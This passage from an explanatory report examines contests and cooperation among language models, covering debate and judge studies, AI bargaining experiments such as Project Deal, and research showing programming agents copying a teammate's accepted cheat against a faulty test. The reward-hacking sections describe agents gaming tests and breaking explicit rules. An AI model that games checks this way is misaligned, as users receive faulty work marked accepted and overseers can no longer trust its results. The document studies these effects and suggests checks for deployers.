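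LivingArena hides the earlier exchange from the answerer, so the answerer can't borrow answers, arguments or style across rounds. The questioner still sees the results, though, and can use them to retarget its questions. Hiding the results from the questioner in some matches would measure the effect of retargeting as well. However, a contest without a shared history has no rebuttals, so it can't test whether a model gives up a correct answer under criticism.

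None of these changes shows how much of an improvement comes from the opponent and how much from answering twice, which takes a matched control without an opponent. In another invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly at first, 68 after looking again alone, and 72 after a contest. The second look explains 8 of the 12 extra correct answers, and the opponent explains at most 4. A second look accounted for most of the rise in agreement in Shu's panel of judges, so without this control, researchers could greatly overestimate what models learn from each other. The control roughly doubles the computation needed for answering, and researchers have to run it for each model.

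A similar check for judges is to record their verdicts before they read the exchange. Carro and colleagues asked judges which of two statements was true, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Without the first verdicts, researchers might have attributed Gemma's errors after the debate to a lack of knowledge. This check works best for questions with known answers, and giving an early verdict may make a judge less likely to change its answer.

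Testing the models on new questions after the contest shows whether a result lasts. In LivingArena's retest, the pattern of failures by model and subject was similar in both halves of the tournament, with a correlation of 0.81. A test for borrowing would also have to remove the opponent's text first, as in the COMMITTEE example. If C then returned to its original strength, its good results against A would have come from seeing A's answers. If C kept the improvement with only a short note of its own, its rating after the contest would partly reflect learning. A retest requires more questions of similar difficulty, and splitting a fixed number between the contest and the retest makes both results less precise.

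## What do these contests suggest about models in use?

Models that work alongside other models are rarely told that only one can win. Two agents (models that can take actions such as running code or making an offer) may be editing the same program or negotiating a sale. Staged contests show some of what models can do in such situations, but they are a poor guide to how often models will do it. Evidence from settings closer to everyday use suggests that competitive wording matters less than which models interact and what they are told counts as success. In one large set of experiments, programming agents broke an explicit rule after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, although nobody had mentioned a rival. That effect largely faded in new conversations, whereas changes made through training can last.

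### Two readings of the same behaviour

On one reading, retargeting and a competitive tone are signs of a general ability to act strategically. A model that exploits an opponent's mistakes in a quiz could also exploit those of a supplier's agent in a negotiation. It would use this ability whenever another agent stood in the way of its task, even if the prompt didn't call that agent an opponent. Two findings fit this reading. Some models worked out rock-paper-scissors programs faster than people did, and LivingArena's questioners returned to weak subjects more often after Chen and colleagues removed the language about attacking weaknesses.

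On the other reading, models follow the prompt and write what usually comes next in that kind of text. Auto-Arena instructed models to target weaknesses, and their training text is full of debates in which people boast and attack each other. A model can continue such a text convincingly without pursuing any aim of its own. Evidence for this reading includes how little Ma and colleagues' models boasted or attacked without the threat of removal, and how readily models match the style around them in ordinary conversation.

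The readings make different predictions once we separate a real conflict of aims from the language of a contest.

| Situation | If models act strategically | If models follow instructions and imitate debates |
|---|---|---|
| Aims conflict, but nobody mentions winning | They work against the other agent, perhaps politely | They do their own task and don't treat the other agent as an opponent |
| The prompt uses competitive language, but aims don't conflict | They change their tone at most | They boast and attack |

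The readings overlap, because a model told to get the best price is following an instruction when it bargains hard. Someone using the model needs to know which cues bring out the behaviour. Sakib and colleagues found that a calmly worded elimination rule increased harmful choices but threatening language alone did not, which fits the strategic reading better.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of the situation in the first row, inspired by something the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one Python program in a different language. They worked for four hours, at first without knowing about each other. According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, the agents called a truce but their users still lost out.

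A truce doesn't fit neatly in either column. The agents must have noticed that their aims conflicted, which goes beyond carrying out an instruction, but they didn't fight to the end. There was one program and three target languages, so even with a truce, most of the users were unlikely to get what they had asked for.

### Bargaining on someone's behalf

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude models trade real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, the models interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them in a shared chat channel without consulting them again. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku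 4.5, a small model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The employees didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides.

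The instructions employees gave their agents evidently changed how the agents talked much more than what they achieved. Some employees had asked their agents to bargain hard, and others had asked them to be friendly. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, the price a seller got or the price a buyer paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions did receive about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. At least one agent did follow its owner's instructions on style, bargaining throughout as a cowboy down on his luck.

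This gives reason to doubt that tone indicates bargaining strength. But with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive. Colleagues trading items such as ping-pong balls have less reason to exploit an advantage than companies do.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more adversarial test. Five models each played both buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, making 15,000 negotiations in all. The seller had a secret minimum price and the buyer a secret maximum. If the minimum is $60 and the maximum $100, there is $40 to divide, and a sale at $88 gives the seller $28 of it, or 70%.

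| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price, but o3 came out ahead in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then lowered its price faster than any of them. As a buyer, it raised its offers more slowly than any other model. Where a deal was possible, o3 also had the highest completion rate in each role, at 95.6% as a seller, despite its high opening prices, and 98.0% as a buyer. Gemini-2.5-Flash raised its offers fastest as a buyer but completed the fewest deals, at 86.4%.

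The prompt recommended these tactics to the models: aggressive opening offers, carefully paced concessions and walking away when appropriate. All five received the same advice, so the differences between them come from how well each one used it. That supports a middle position between the two readings, in which the strategy comes from the instructions but how well it is carried out depends on the model.

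Whether o3 adapted to its opponents is less clear. As a seller, it took 88.4% of the available gain from Gemini-2.5-Flash and 67.7% from a copy of itself. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as o3 finding out how much each buyer will pay. But a fixed habit can look like adaptation here, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. A seller that opens high against everyone and lowers its price until the buyer accepts would produce the same pattern, because Gemini-2.5-Flash accepts sooner than o3 does.

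Other bargaining studies give more reason for doubt. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models told what the other side valued took this into account early and accurately in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the agreements. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model could predict and what it did.

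Hard bargaining also isn't always the best approach, or the one models take. MIT Sloan describes a tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts were written by people from over 40 countries. Warmer agents tended to get better results, while aggressive agents won good terms but more often failed to reach a deal. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), language models tended to trade conservatively, while statistical programs gained more by making aggressive offers, many of which the other players rejected. Models may therefore bargain less aggressively in ordinary use than when their prompts are full of tactics.

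### A cheat that spreads among teammates

Buyers and sellers have opposed interests, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents with no rival. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents tried to solve programming problems in which one faulty test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents' instructions were not to write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could still cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected. Researchers use the term reward hacking for exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score.

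Most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, they cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each member had submitted and whether it was accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of the teammate's example, because the team instructions also contained an extra sentence saying that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. When the record was empty, that sentence alone raised cheating from 4 of 68 cases to 30 of 68. A later experiment gives a fairer comparison, because it varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

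| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, and it has practical consequences. When an agent adopts another's method, the user receives a faulty program marked as accepted. Learning from other models led agents here to do something their instructions prohibited, whereas in the debates between judge models it produced a wrong verdict at worst.

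Agents seem to copy a cheat mainly because a working, accepted example is in their context, whoever wrote it. When Vaid presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, agents copied it in 72 of 84 cases, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared to come from a teammate.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat could act as permission or could show the agent a method that works, and both seem to contribute. Agents copied a cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted than when it marked the same code as rejected, which suggests that permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway, so for many, seeing the method was enough.

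Vaid also added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty. The note didn't affect whether the cheat would pass, so it should have made no difference to an agent that considered only acceptance. But it reduced copying by gpt-4.1 from 86% to 44%, so that model was apparently responding in part to what seemed legitimate. For gpt-5.6-luna, copying fell only from 95% to 81%.

These results are hard to explain as imitation of debates, because there was no debate and no mention of winning. They still fit a broader version of the instruction-following reading, in which models look through the context for signs of what the user really wants and give a mark of acceptance more weight than a written rule. They also fit the strategic reading, since agents cheated more once they knew how to succeed. We can't assume that rivals would influence each other as much, because an agent might distrust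 a rival's code, though it might also copy it more eagerly to avoid falling behind.

Models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid notes that in a different setting, Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Knowing who developed a model is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave.

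The habit carried over to new tasks, but mostly within the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty. Those whose first record had also been empty cheated 32% of the time. Vaid then ran a version close to the COMMITTEE test described earlier, in which a fresh agent received only the notes of the agent before it. The rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, that 7-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

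The largest experiment showed the same limit. Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the latest code of six neighbours. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### When a change outlasts the conversation

A team's code, shared notes and stored messages can bring an old cheat into a new conversation. Deleting that text should end its influence, but a change made by training stays in the weights.

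*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an early example of training a model on contests. Two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, debated questions about short stories. One defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater wrote an opening speech, read the other's, and then wrote a second.

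The model first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then practised against itself. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the software continued the debate from each. The score for each speech was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side at the end, and training made the higher-scoring speech more likely. This stage didn't use the correct answers, so the model learned only from how well it convinced the judge.

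In a tournament between versions of the model, the implied win rate rose from 31% before debate training to 67% after it. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, although the training didn't reward accuracy. For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to persuade the judge with no opponent. It became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the model trained without an opponent mostly repeated its earlier quotations.

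The debater had learned to present evidence, but there is little sign that it had learned to answer its opponent. The judge was right 77% of the time in real debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both sides by persuaders that had never seen each other's arguments. It was equally accurate in debates with only one speech per side, which left no room for a reply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which tested more recent models up to Claude Opus 4.6, similarly found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. Training can therefore help a model win more contests without making it any better at adapting during one.

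In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to use what others write. A model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem. The software picks one answer with the most common result and one with the second most common, and shows both to the model in random order. The model then writes new answers. Training rewards every correct answer, both before and after this step, rather than winning a debate, so the model has to work out which solution to trust.

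The tests of self-debate training used four sets of competition-style mathematics problems, with five copies of a model reading one another's answers once and then voting. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accuracy was 53.6% after ordinary training and 61.6% after self-debate training. Of this gain of 8 percentage points, 2.5 came from the copies' first answers, since the accuracy of a vote on those rose from 54.2% to 56.7%. The other 5.5 came from reading the other copies' answers, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points after ordinary training but raised it by 4.9 points after self-debate training.

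So most of the gain came when the copies read each other's work. Some of it could still come from reconsidering an answer, because the comparison is with a vote on first answers, not with copies that reconsidered alone. The training also raised the model's average accuracy when it worked alone, from 52.7% to 56.3%. The gains were smaller for a weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B, which went from 33.6% to 35.8% in debate.

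Bergemann and colleagues show how training on contests can teach a model the wrong lesson. They first trained Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They then trained the Qwen3 models in negotiations against GPT-4.1, rewarding well-formed moves, consistent offers and a larger share of the gain. These results are for the smaller model against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training.

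| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After practice for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the gain, as buyer | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| Deals reached where one was possible, as buyer | 57.0% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Sales at a loss where no price suited both sides, as seller | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation more than tripled the buyer's share of the gain against an unfamiliar opponent, with no record of earlier negotiations to draw on. Unlike the changes within a conversation, this learning carried over to new negotiations, but practice for reward then undid almost all of it. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the scoring. A model got nothing for its share of the gain whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a loss, but any profitable deal earned something, so the model learned to close deals, including bad ones.

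Someone who sees a model cheat or bargain hard can check whether the context caused it by starting a new conversation with none of the old text. If the behaviour disappears, it came from the context, and clearing or correcting the shared record may be enough. If it remains, it probably comes from the standing instructions or the weights. The user can rule out the instructions by changing them. If the cause is the weights, only more training or a different model will change the behaviour.

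### What a deployer can check

A company deploying a model can test it with the models it will deal with in use, because an average can hide a serious problem with one partner. In the Yale study, 200 of the products had a seller's minimum above the buyer's maximum, so any sale would leave someone with a loss. As a seller, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 2.3% of these cases, averaged over five buyers. With o3 as the buyer, the rate was 11.5%. Since 11.5/5 = 2.3, all of its losses came against o3, and a company that tested it only with the other four buyers would have seen none of them.

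Finding such a problem also takes enough trials. If the true loss rate is 11.5%, the chance of seeing no losses in 20 negotiations is 0.885²⁰, or about 9%. In 50 negotiations, it is about 0.2%.

Elasky and colleagues propose a similar check for companies that use one model to criticise another's answers for a judge model. In their tests on programming and logic problems, adding a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. A company can measure both on a sample of problems with known answers. This rule comes from only five pairings, so it may not hold for others.

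A company needs to test each pairing with and without competitive wording, keeping the task, information and rewards the same. For a purchasing agent, one prompt might ask it to buy at the best price below a limit, and the other might add that it must beat the seller. If only the tone changes, the company can choose whichever tone suits its customers. If the agent starts lying or accepting worse deals, the extra wording is harmful. If it behaves badly under both prompts, removing the word "beat" won't help, and the company has to look at the goal it has set or at the agent's partner.

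A matched control that replaces the partner's messages with neutral ones would show how much the partner contributes. In each version, the company should measure prices, errors and broken rules instead of relying on users' impressions, because the employees represented by Haiku thought their deals were as fair as everyone else's.

Evaluations of agents that share work should include a flawed example in the shared record, both with and without a mark of acceptance. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. The timing of warnings matters too. After an honest teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat hadn't yet been labelled in the record, but 82% cheated if it had already been marked as accepted.
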